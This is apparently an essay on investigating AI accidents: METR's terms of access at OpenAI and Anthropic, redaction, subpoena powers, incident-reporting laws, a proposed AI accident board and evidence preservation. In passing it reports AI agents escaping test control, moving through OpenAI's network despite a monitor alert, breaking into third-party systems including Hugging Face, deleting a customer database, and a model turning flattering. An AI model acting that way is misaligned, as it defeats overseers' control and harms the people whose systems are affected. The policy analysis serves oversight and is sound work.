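Companies have some reason to worry about outsiders' security. METR's *Updates* describe two incidents at METR in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably insist that investigators work in its offices and on its computers, but security concerns don't justify limiting what they see there.

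METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how the company had compiled the data. The law firm that investigated Cruise interviewed 88 people. METR needed fewer interviews because it was not examining management decisions, but this also meant they could not explain why OpenAI missed its chance in May. An investigator who has to examine such decisions should be able to choose the witnesses and interview them without a manager in the room. The witnesses also need written permission to discuss confidential matters, because they may otherwise fear for their jobs.

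The extra days on site depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It invited the researchers back after their first two reports had raised questions about the data and described gaps in it, but it could have let those reports stand. A good clause would link the deadline to the delivery of evidence so that the company has nothing to gain from delay, for example by giving investigators two weeks from the day they receive the last records they requested.

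### Payment and other ties

METR took no fee from OpenAI, in line with its policy, but it accepted about $400,000 of free credits, which made the analysis possible. Such credits are less tempting than cash because METR used them up on the investigation, but they leave the investigator dependent on the company for a working tool. METR can also afford to turn down fees, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A smaller research group might have to charge, and should then ask for the money in advance.

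SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too many other ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants. That may be true, but such strict rules would also disqualify many of the few people who can do the work. It would be more practical to add someone from outside this circle, such as an experienced transport accident investigator, who could at least notice when the specialists were being too lenient.

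An investigator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. In a footnote to its August report, METR wrote that it relies on good working relationships with companies. It knew that the report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future accidents, and this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is to its credit, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

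OpenAI's feedback on the draft also went beyond redactions, and METR made corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The Japanese bar federation's ban on showing drafts to the company would have prevented such feedback, but it would also have kept OpenAI's engineers from correcting real mistakes. As a compromise, the agreement could limit the company to written factual corrections, which the investigators may publish with the report.

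### Criticism of the OpenAI engagement

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outside investigators and accept that it may have had legitimate reasons for limiting their work. They object that a company with so much at stake chose both the investigators and the evidence they were shown, and that it also decides how to respond to the findings. Arnold and Llerena made a similar point in comments that Common Dreams published. As far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

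METR's reasonable reply is that bringing in independent researchers early, while the company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. OpenAI's staff made time for questions during an unusually busy period and provided unredacted transcripts, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. An investigator who had insisted on ideal terms might have started months later or not at all.

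The investigators share much of the critics' concern. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers on the team, wrote that society should not have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in external investigators or share data. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI analysis.

The critics are right about the terms, even though OpenAI did more than the terms required. It supplied more data when METR complained about gaps, and the published report contained much that was embarrassing to the company. But another developer could sign the same agreement, refuse every further request, and still announce that independent experts had investigated, and most readers would not notice the difference. If the OpenAI engagement is to be a precedent, the next contract should include the later visits and the fuller data.

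### Redaction and publication

A veto lets a company suppress a whole report, and METR has worked under one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. This is reassuring about one review but is weak evidence about vetoes in general, because the public does not normally hear about blocked reports. Authors who know about a veto may also soften their criticism before the company asks.

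OpenAI's agreement let it redact any non-public information, which includes almost everything an investigator learns inside a company, even the most damaging findings. In practice, OpenAI used this power mainly to protect intellectual property. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

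A paraphrase is a poor substitute for the original wording when people disagree about what an agent was trying to do. OpenAI may well have needed to withhold some passages, but a limit of thirty is an imprecise way to protect secrets because it applies equally to harmless passages. It would be better to list the kinds of information the company may remove, such as personal data, unfixed security flaws and named trade secrets, and to require a reason for each cut. The two sides can also agree in advance on an outsider to settle disputes. The third-party committee at the Japanese manufacturer Tenma had an even stronger position because it made the cuts itself.

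At the outset, METR secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its engagement. Its report also opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to METR's conclusions. Without these disclosures, a reader would not know that OpenAI had chosen the dates or excluded the question of training, and might take the absence of any finding on training as good news. The right to describe the terms is easy to overlook in a negotiation because granting it requires nothing of the company at the time, but without it the company can later treat the agreement itself as secret.

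### METR's agreements with Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR broader access after accidents of its own. In four incidents, its Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026, while it was still discussing a review with METR, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The two had signed an agreement by September.

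Anthropic says that METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with OpenAI's original two days. An extension needs both sides to agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR "as much time as it deems necessary", but a right to that time would be a stronger guarantee.

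The arrangement was useful even before METR reported anything. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set the scan had missed, which led it to the fourth incident, from January. If METR had asked only for the records of the known incidents, Anthropic might not have looked at those transcripts.

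METR does not appear to have published a report on the Claude incidents yet. Its list of updates does not include one, and the latest entries are from 5 November. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. If the original eight weeks began when the agreement was signed, they would have ended in November. The investigation may therefore have been extended, or METR may still be negotiating over the text.

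On 15 October, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, giving METR staff continuing access that does not depend on any particular accident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the six employees can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

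An embedded team would be very helpful after an accident because it would already know the systems and have its permissions, so nobody would spend the first week negotiating while evidence disappeared. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their blind spots. SE Gyges objects, more seriously, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The risk is greatest just after a bad accident, when the company has most to hide. A contract could reduce that risk by fixing a minimum term and allowing METR to announce any early termination and give its own account of the reasons.

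### Wide access without wide publication

METR had already worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question unrelated to accidents. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had far more access than at OpenAI, but still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

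METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

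METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used this right well by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

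The missing evidence matters because METR's estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it. Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. An accountant's opinion is useful without the underlying invoices because accountants broadly agree on how to read invoices, whereas AI evaluators do not yet agree on how to read their evidence.

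Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a fair reason in a report about how to make progress faster, but it is less convincing for most of an accident report. Rivals gain little commercial advantage from learning how a test environment failed, and learning this may help them avoid the same accident. Unfortunately, the reason is strongest for the part that explains why the model misbehaved, because that may require describing how the company trained it. OpenAI's redactions about its research model were of this kind.

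If a company will not publish such details, the agreement should let a second outside body read the full report and state publicly whether the cuts change its meaning. This body must have had no part in the investigation and have no prospect of work from the company. METR has done something close to this for Anthropic's own reports. For its October 2025 review of a risk report, METR received some unredacted internal materials and tried to indicate where its conclusions drew on evidence the public could not see.

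## What an investigator can compel and what it can only request

An access agreement binds only the company that signs it. A third-party committee, a law firm or an evaluator such as METR cannot summon a witness, search a supplier's servers or punish anyone for lying to it. Statutes give compulsory powers to courts and certain public bodies. A private committee has to rely on the company's own authority, which is of little use when someone else holds the evidence.

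### What a private committee can reach

Employers have considerable authority over current staff. A company owns its email accounts, its code and most of its laptops, so it can give a committee access to them within the limits of privacy law. It can also order employees to attend an interview, and may dismiss those who refuse. Marsh & McLennan, a US insurance broker, dismissed two executives who would not answer questions about rigged bids, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it had good cause. Some other countries protect employees more. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1977, in a case about Fuji Heavy Industries, that ordinary workers need not help investigate a colleague unless helping is part of their job or reasonably necessary for doing it.

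The threat of dismissal is least effective against the most important witnesses. An engineer who fears prosecution may prefer to lose the job, and a former employee can't be dismissed. This is a particular problem at AI developers, whose researchers often move to competitors that may not want them to talk about their old work.

Suppliers and model providers only have to give the company what their contracts require, and standard terms rarely require help with an investigation. A provider may have good reasons to refuse. Its logs may contain other customers' data, its engineers may have to reveal trade secrets to explain them, and whatever it hands over could help someone sue it. Customers and victims have no obligation to help the company. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity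 failures* (2026). OpenAI's investigators could have asked the owners of those datasets about the damage, but could not have required them to answer.

Even a company that wants to help may not be free to share its records. Transcripts of an AI system often include what users typed, such as medical histories, passwords and information about other people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for giving such material to investigators, limits it to what they need, and restricts sending it outside the EU. These rules usually slow an investigation rather than stop it, because the company can remove names or let the committee read the records on its premises. The company may also agree to share trade secrets if it trusts the people who will see them.

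Evidence held abroad can be harder to get. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval, and a 1968 French law restricts the export of commercial and technical information for use in foreign proceedings. Courts can request evidence from each other under treaties, but a private committee cannot use these treaties. It can hire local lawyers and engineers to read the records there and report as much as the law allows, but it must then trust their reading.

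### How a committee can respond

A company has much more bargaining power before it signs a supply contract than after an accident. The contract can require the provider to keep logs for a fixed period, preserve them on notice, deliver them to investigators within a set number of days and make an engineer available for questions. A severance agreement can make part of a departing employee's payment depend on answering questions for a year or two. But small customers can't dictate such contract terms to a large AI developer. PocketOS, the car-rental software firm whose database a coding agent deleted, was too small to negotiate its own clause with Anthropic. Insurers or trade associations might do better by asking for the same clause on behalf of thousands of customers.

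People affected by an accident can sometimes obtain records that the committee cannot. Under the GDPR, individuals may ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, so a person harmed by a chatbot could request the conversation and give it to the investigators. The copy may be incomplete, but getting it does not depend on the provider's willingness to help the committee.

If someone still refuses, the committee should record the refusal in its report, with the date of the request, the reason given and the question left unanswered. Publicity puts pressure on a large company that sells to cautious customers, but much less on an engineer who left two years ago. A committee should also be slower to name a private individual who has no duty to help.

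Drawing conclusions from a refusal is riskier. A court can sometimes tell a jury to assume that missing evidence was unfavourable to whoever destroyed it, but courts do this after hearing both sides, which a committee usually hasn't done. If a provider withholds the logs of an agent that deleted a customer's database, the customer's own records might still show that the command came from the agent's account while no employee was logged in. The committee could then fairly conclude that the agent sent it. It could not conclude that the provider had known of the fault and hidden it, because a provider with nothing to hide might refuse on its lawyers' advice. The refusal adds a little to a suspicion that other evidence already supports, but it should not be the only support.

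### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for an investigator with real powers. It can subpoena witnesses and records, enter the site of an accident and test the wreckage. If someone defies a subpoena, it can ask a federal court to enforce it. It cannot fine anyone or order a recall, and it mainly issues recommendations.

The board rarely has to force the manufacturers to cooperate, because it lets them take part. Under its "party system", it invites companies and agencies whose products or staff were involved in an accident to contribute engineers. These parties see the factual evidence as it comes in and may propose findings at the end. In return, they accept the board's direction and agree not to release information about the investigation without its consent. They may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

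Tesla broke this bargain in 2018. On 23 March, a Tesla Model X with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. During the investigation, Tesla published data from the car and told the press that the driver must not have been paying attention. In April the board removed Tesla as a party. Tesla said it had withdrawn, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than about safety. The board could still subpoena Tesla's evidence. Its final report, published in early 2020, attributed the crash to Autopilot steering the car out of its lane and to a distracted driver who relied on the system too much. It also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention poorly.

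In April 2018, a committee without powers would have had to either tolerate Tesla's statements or object and risk losing the data.

Uber stayed a party to an investigation that began in March 2018, after one of its automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The board reported that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, had repeatedly changed its classification of her, and had no provision for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Outsiders probably could not have worked this out without Uber's engineers. The drawback of the arrangement is that the firms under investigation help to assemble the facts and learn them before the victims' families, who have no seat. The board's subpoena power and its control over the final text make this tolerable. METR's work at OpenAI resembled the party system in reverse, because the company decided whether the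 investigator could take part.

### British inspectors and the Horizon inquiry

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors to investigate one kind of AI accident, incidents involving self-driving vehicles on the road. Under the Act, their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, take evidence away and require people to give information, and obstructing them is an offence. The government planned to have the Act fully implemented in the second half of 2027, so these powers have little track record yet. They don't extend to other kinds of AI accident, so the inspectors couldn't investigate a coding agent that wiped a hospital's records, even if the failure was similar.

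A public inquiry can cover any subject, but only if a minister sets it up. Its powers depend on its legal form, as the Post Office Horizon inquiry shows. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, which reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. More than 900 people who ran branches were convicted of theft, false accounting and similar offences, and the Post Office itself prosecuted many of them. Horizon was conventional software, but the courts accepted its output over the word of the people it harmed, and they could easily do the same with an AI system.

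In 2020 the UK government set up a non-statutory inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system, which could only invite witnesses. A leading group of victims refused to take part because it thought the inquiry too weak. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and on 1 June the government converted the inquiry into a statutory one under the Inquiries Act 2005. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, could then order people to testify under oath and produce documents, and anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse could be fined or imprisoned.

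These powers did not make the evidence arrive on time. In July 2023 Williams postponed the testimony of Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had helped to convict branch managers, because the Post Office had found thousands of possibly relevant documents at the last moment. Williams then issued formal orders for documents, backed by the threat of criminal penalties. Jenkins finally testified in June 2024, and the first volume of the report appeared in July 2025, four years after the conversion. An AI developer might have replaced its models several times in that period. The wait was justified for Horizon, since the victims needed an authoritative account of decisions going back two decades, but an investigation into why an agent escaped from a test last week would need to produce findings much sooner.

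### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a public review board without subpoena power. A presidential order of May 2021 led to the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts within the Department of Homeland Security. Its purpose was to study major cyberattacks as the NTSB studies crashes, and companies' cooperation was voluntary.

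Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was on a Chinese group that had broken into Microsoft's email service the summer before and read the messages of senior US officials. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had publicly offered an explanation of how the hackers stole a crucial signing key, later found no evidence for it, and left it uncorrected for months. Microsoft amended its account in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board got this correction without any power to compel answers, but Microsoft sold a great deal of software to the government, and ignoring the board would have been expensive. A company that didn't sell to the government would have found it easier to refuse, and in 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board a limited subpoena power.

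Congress did not give the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies, and never finished that review. It had done useful work without subpoena power, but because it existed by executive order, an administration could dismiss its members with a memo.

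### Duties to report in AI law

Current AI laws mostly require companies to report incidents to the authorities. The company writes the report, so the government needs further powers to check whether it is true.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Must the company investigate? | What can the authority do? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national market surveillance authority | Yes, without delay | Demand documents and data and, under conditions, source code | August 2026 in the original text |
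| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | It must track and document incidents and possible remedies | Demand information and access to the model | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | No express duty | The attorney general can sue for penalties | January 2026 |
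| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | No express duty | The attorney general can sue for penalties | January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must also inform them before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider need not wait for permission, but the rule is still a good one, because an engineer who retrains a model to see whether the fault disappears may destroy the only version that had it.

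Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The article has little to apply to until those rules take effect, so a provider should check which date governs its own product.

The EU can investigate general-purpose models under its AI Act. The Commission can require a developer to supply information and, if this is not enough, can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.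 The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the July accident happened during testing. The Commission might still be able to ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public but ran few of the attackers.

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. The state's emergency office receives the reports, but the law gives it no power to question engineers or search records. New York's RAISE Act originally had a different trigger, which was death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The amended version allows only 72 hours for a report and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. California's officials concluded that the July incident was not reportable under that definition.

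Federal proposals have followed the same pattern. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill drafted in July 2026, covers risks that include a model evading its developer's control. Its reporting duty would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart" and lists its main parts as transparency, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and limits on state law. An accident investigator is not among them.

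### What a lawsuit can extract

A state attorney general has compulsory powers, and California's has used them on OpenAI. Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) then announced a subpoena ordering the company to hand over information. Xinhua dates the subpoena to 30 September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

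The subpoenas produced very little, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. The state says OpenAI provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with only high-level descriptions of some incidents. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes the case as partly about obstruction. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

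These are one side's allegations, and a complaint is likely to describe the other side unfavorably. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded poorly to the state's subpoena but acknowledged that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Some of the other 50 or so may have been trivial, and the total depends on how "losing control" is defined. But METR's investigation could not have produced the figure, because its agreed terms excluded any wider pattern of incidents.

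The lawsuit gives the state stronger powers. In discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose evidence to the other, California can demand OpenAI's internal documents, require written answers under oath and question named employees. A judge decides disputes over what is relevant or secret and can penalise a party that disobeys.

Constantin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, traced to agents using a message board to move around OpenAI's network, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. A deposition could establish who decided this, what they had seen and whether anyone disagreed. It could also settle a discrepancy about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's published account says its inquiry began with an alert from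 inside its own network.

Courts can obtain more evidence from AI companies than an investigator who relies on voluntary cooperation is likely to get. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

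Yet a lawsuit is an odd way to learn from an accident. California is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so its lawyers will look for proof of misleading statements and a danger to the public. They don't need to find out which training run taught the agents to collaborate unless that helps prove one of those claims. Discovery can take years, and judges often let companies keep sensitive documents under seal. If the parties settle, the public may never see most of what the state found. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Those lawsuits give the company another reason to say as little as possible in writing.

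Congress can issue subpoenas too. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have signaled that they plan to investigate AI companies. Hearings can bring out documents quickly and embarrass people who deserve it, but they are less suited to working patiently through a thousand transcripts.

### Should there be an AI accident board?

Proposals for a permanent investigator predate the July incident. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) compared reporting systems in health care, transport and cybersecurity for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that was hard to compare. Transport had boards that looked for root causes and based safety measures on them. Dixon and Frase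 recommended an independent agency to do the same for significant AI incidents. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers be required to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and to notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would then become involved in dealing with them.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Two months later, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Subpoena power matters in any such bill because a board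 without it would depend on the companies' consent, as METR did.

The main reason to create a board is that nobody now has both the power to find out why an AI accident happened and the job of doing so. Prosecutors and attorneys general have the power, but their job is to prove violations. METR's role was closer to this, but it could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. A board could also follow an accident across several companies, which is hardly possible today. In the PocketOS case, a board could have demanded records from all three suppliers and compared them.

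A government would find it hard to staff an AI investigation board, but less hard than many people think. Few researchers can explain why a model misbehaves, and AI developers pay them far more than a public agency could. But the NTSB borrows much of its expertise from the parties to its investigations, and an AI board could do the same. It could also hire evaluators such as METR by contract and give them the legal access they have lacked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, shows that a state can recruit some of these people with enough effort.

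Companies will object that a board would hold dangerous secrets. A full set of transcripts from the July attack contains working methods for breaking into computers, and training details could help competitors or foreign governments. A leak would be serious, and government agencies have leaked before. The board should therefore read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, copy only what it needs, and delay publishing technical details until the vulnerabilities are fixed. It would still make the final decision on what to publish, a power METR did not have.

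The best objection to an AI board is probably that it would be too slow. The NTSB's Mountain View investigation took almost two years. An AI developer could release and retire several models in that time, so even a perfect explanation might come after people had stopped using the system. But the NTSB also publishes early facts, as it did 39 days after the Waymo collision in Santa Monica, and it can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. An AI board would need to do both routinely. Where a company has already invited capable outsiders to investigate, the board could let them begin, secure its own copy of the evidence, and step in if they lost access.

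Cost is a weaker argument. The NTSB has roughly 400 employees and spends about $140 million a year on every kind of transport accident. An AI board that chose a dozen serious incidents a year to investigate could be much smaller. METR's fundraising in 2026 suggests that money on this scale is available for examining AI models.

Better enforcement of existing law would produce more penalties and more defensive companies, but it would still be nobody's job to explain an accident. At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December 2026, members indicated that current legislation might already provide suitable ways to enforce the rules on AI, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Republicans there complained that federal agencies were failing to enforce existing laws, according to Johnson's December report. They may be right about enforcement.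 California's suit shows how broadly an old nuisance law can be applied.

It seems worth creating a narrow board with the power to investigate developers of the most capable models and a duty to help other agencies that lack AI expertise. The bodies that already investigate road accidents can continue to do so. Congress should establish the board by statute, given how the Cyber Safety Review Board ended. Even a statute offers limited protection from politics, since the White House removed the vice-chair of the NTSB, a statutory board, in May 2025.

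### Compulsion and candour

An investigator with more power over witnesses may learn less from them. An engineer who must testify, and who knows that a prosecutor will see the transcript, will consult a lawyer and answer only the question asked. Investigators often learn where to look from remarks that witnesses volunteer, such as "I always thought that was a bit odd", and they cannot obtain these by subpoena.

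US law limits how an aviation investigator's work can be used in court. No part of an NTSB accident report can be evidence in a lawsuit for damages from that accident. The protection covers the board's analysis and its statement of probable cause. Investigators' factual reports can still be used, as can the wreckage and the company's own records. Families therefore have to prove their case without the board's conclusions, but they still have access to the facts they need.

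For lesser events, the US has a separate, voluntary reporting system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed the names and passed on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty for it, although accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA runs the system instead of the aviation regulator, which matters because NASA cannot take away anyone's licence. Wei and Heim suggest a similar separation for AI.

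The separation is weaker in Japan. In 1997 a Japan Airlines aircraft pitched violently on its approach to Nagoya, and a flight attendant later died of her injuries. Prosecutors charged the captain and used the accident investigators' report as evidence. The courts acquitted him, but pilots' groups protested that nobody would speak openly to investigators if the findings could be used in a criminal trial. Staff at an AI laboratory would have equally good reason to fear this.

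The chair of a British inquiry can ask the attorney general to promise that prosecutors will not use a witness's testimony against that witness. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, obtained such a promise in 2020 after several witnesses threatened to stay silent. In the Horizon inquiry, Jenkins asked for a similar promise, but the chair, Williams, declined to seek one. Jenkins kept the ordinary right not to incriminate himself, and testified for four days anyway. Victims in both cases had reason to resent any protection for people who might have harmed them, though the promise covers only the witness's own words and leaves prosecutors free to use all other evidence.

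An AI board would have one advantage over an aviation investigator, because much of its best evidence would be transcripts, training records and alerts that computers create automatically before lawyers are involved. Demanding these records would do little to make people less candid, so the board should have strong powers to obtain records and give strong protection to interviews. Courts could still obtain the original logs from the company, but could not use the board's interviews or its conclusions about cause to decide who should pay. The protection should not cover deliberate lies or the destruction of evidence.

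If investigators can demand records, companies might react by recording less. They could delete transcripts sooner, or tell staff to discuss worrying results by telephone. A right to demand records therefore has to come with a duty to keep them that begins before the accident.

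## Preserving the evidence and checking that it is complete

An AI accident usually leaves many more records than a plane crash, but most are on computers still in use, and some are deleted on a schedule. Aviation loses evidence in a similar way. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and because it kept only the last two hours of sound, it recorded over the accident. AI investigators have to stop such losses quickly, then work out what is missing from the records they have.

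### What to save

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the evidence into three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information.

Activity logs record the agent's inputs (the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any web pages or files it read) and its outputs (its written reasoning and actions). They should also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, because a filter there may have failed even if the model worked normally.

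System documentation and access cover the exact version of the model, its settings, a log of recent changes, and enough access to run it again. One important setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Investigators can use the change log to check whether an update introduced the fault. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. That would be very hard to work out without a record of the changes.

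Tool information covers the tools the agent could use, its permissions, whose credentials it had, and the state of each tool before and after the accident. Transcripts often lack this information. For example, a transcript of the PocketOS accident might show the command that deleted the database, but not that the cloud provider's service would also delete the backups.

Investigators of a company's decisions need staff messages, which Ezell and colleagues do not list. Only messages and interviews are likely to explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

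| Evidence | How it usually disappears | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and prompts | The provider deletes them after a fixed period, or a crash wipes the latest part | Suspend deletion, and ask the provider in writing to keep its copy |
| System and network logs | New entries overwrite old ones, or an intruder edits them | Copy them to storage that the AI system cannot reach |
| Model version and weights (the numbers that make up the model) | The provider updates or retires the model, or deletes it as dangerous | Record the exact version and seal a copy |
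| Tool permissions | Responders revoke them | Export the full list before revoking anything |
| Configuration, and evaluation or deployment settings | An engineer corrects the setting that caused the accident | Save the settings as they were at the time |
| Training records | A team clears storage for its next project | Keep the data, the scores the model received and its earlier versions |
| Staff messages | Chat programs delete them automatically, or the company wipes a departing employee's laptop | Turn off automatic deletion and tell staff in writing what to keep |

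A company should not rely on individual employees to preserve relevant chats. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats relevant to a lawsuit by Epic Games. Google had largely let employees decide which chats to save, and the rest were deleted after 24 hours.

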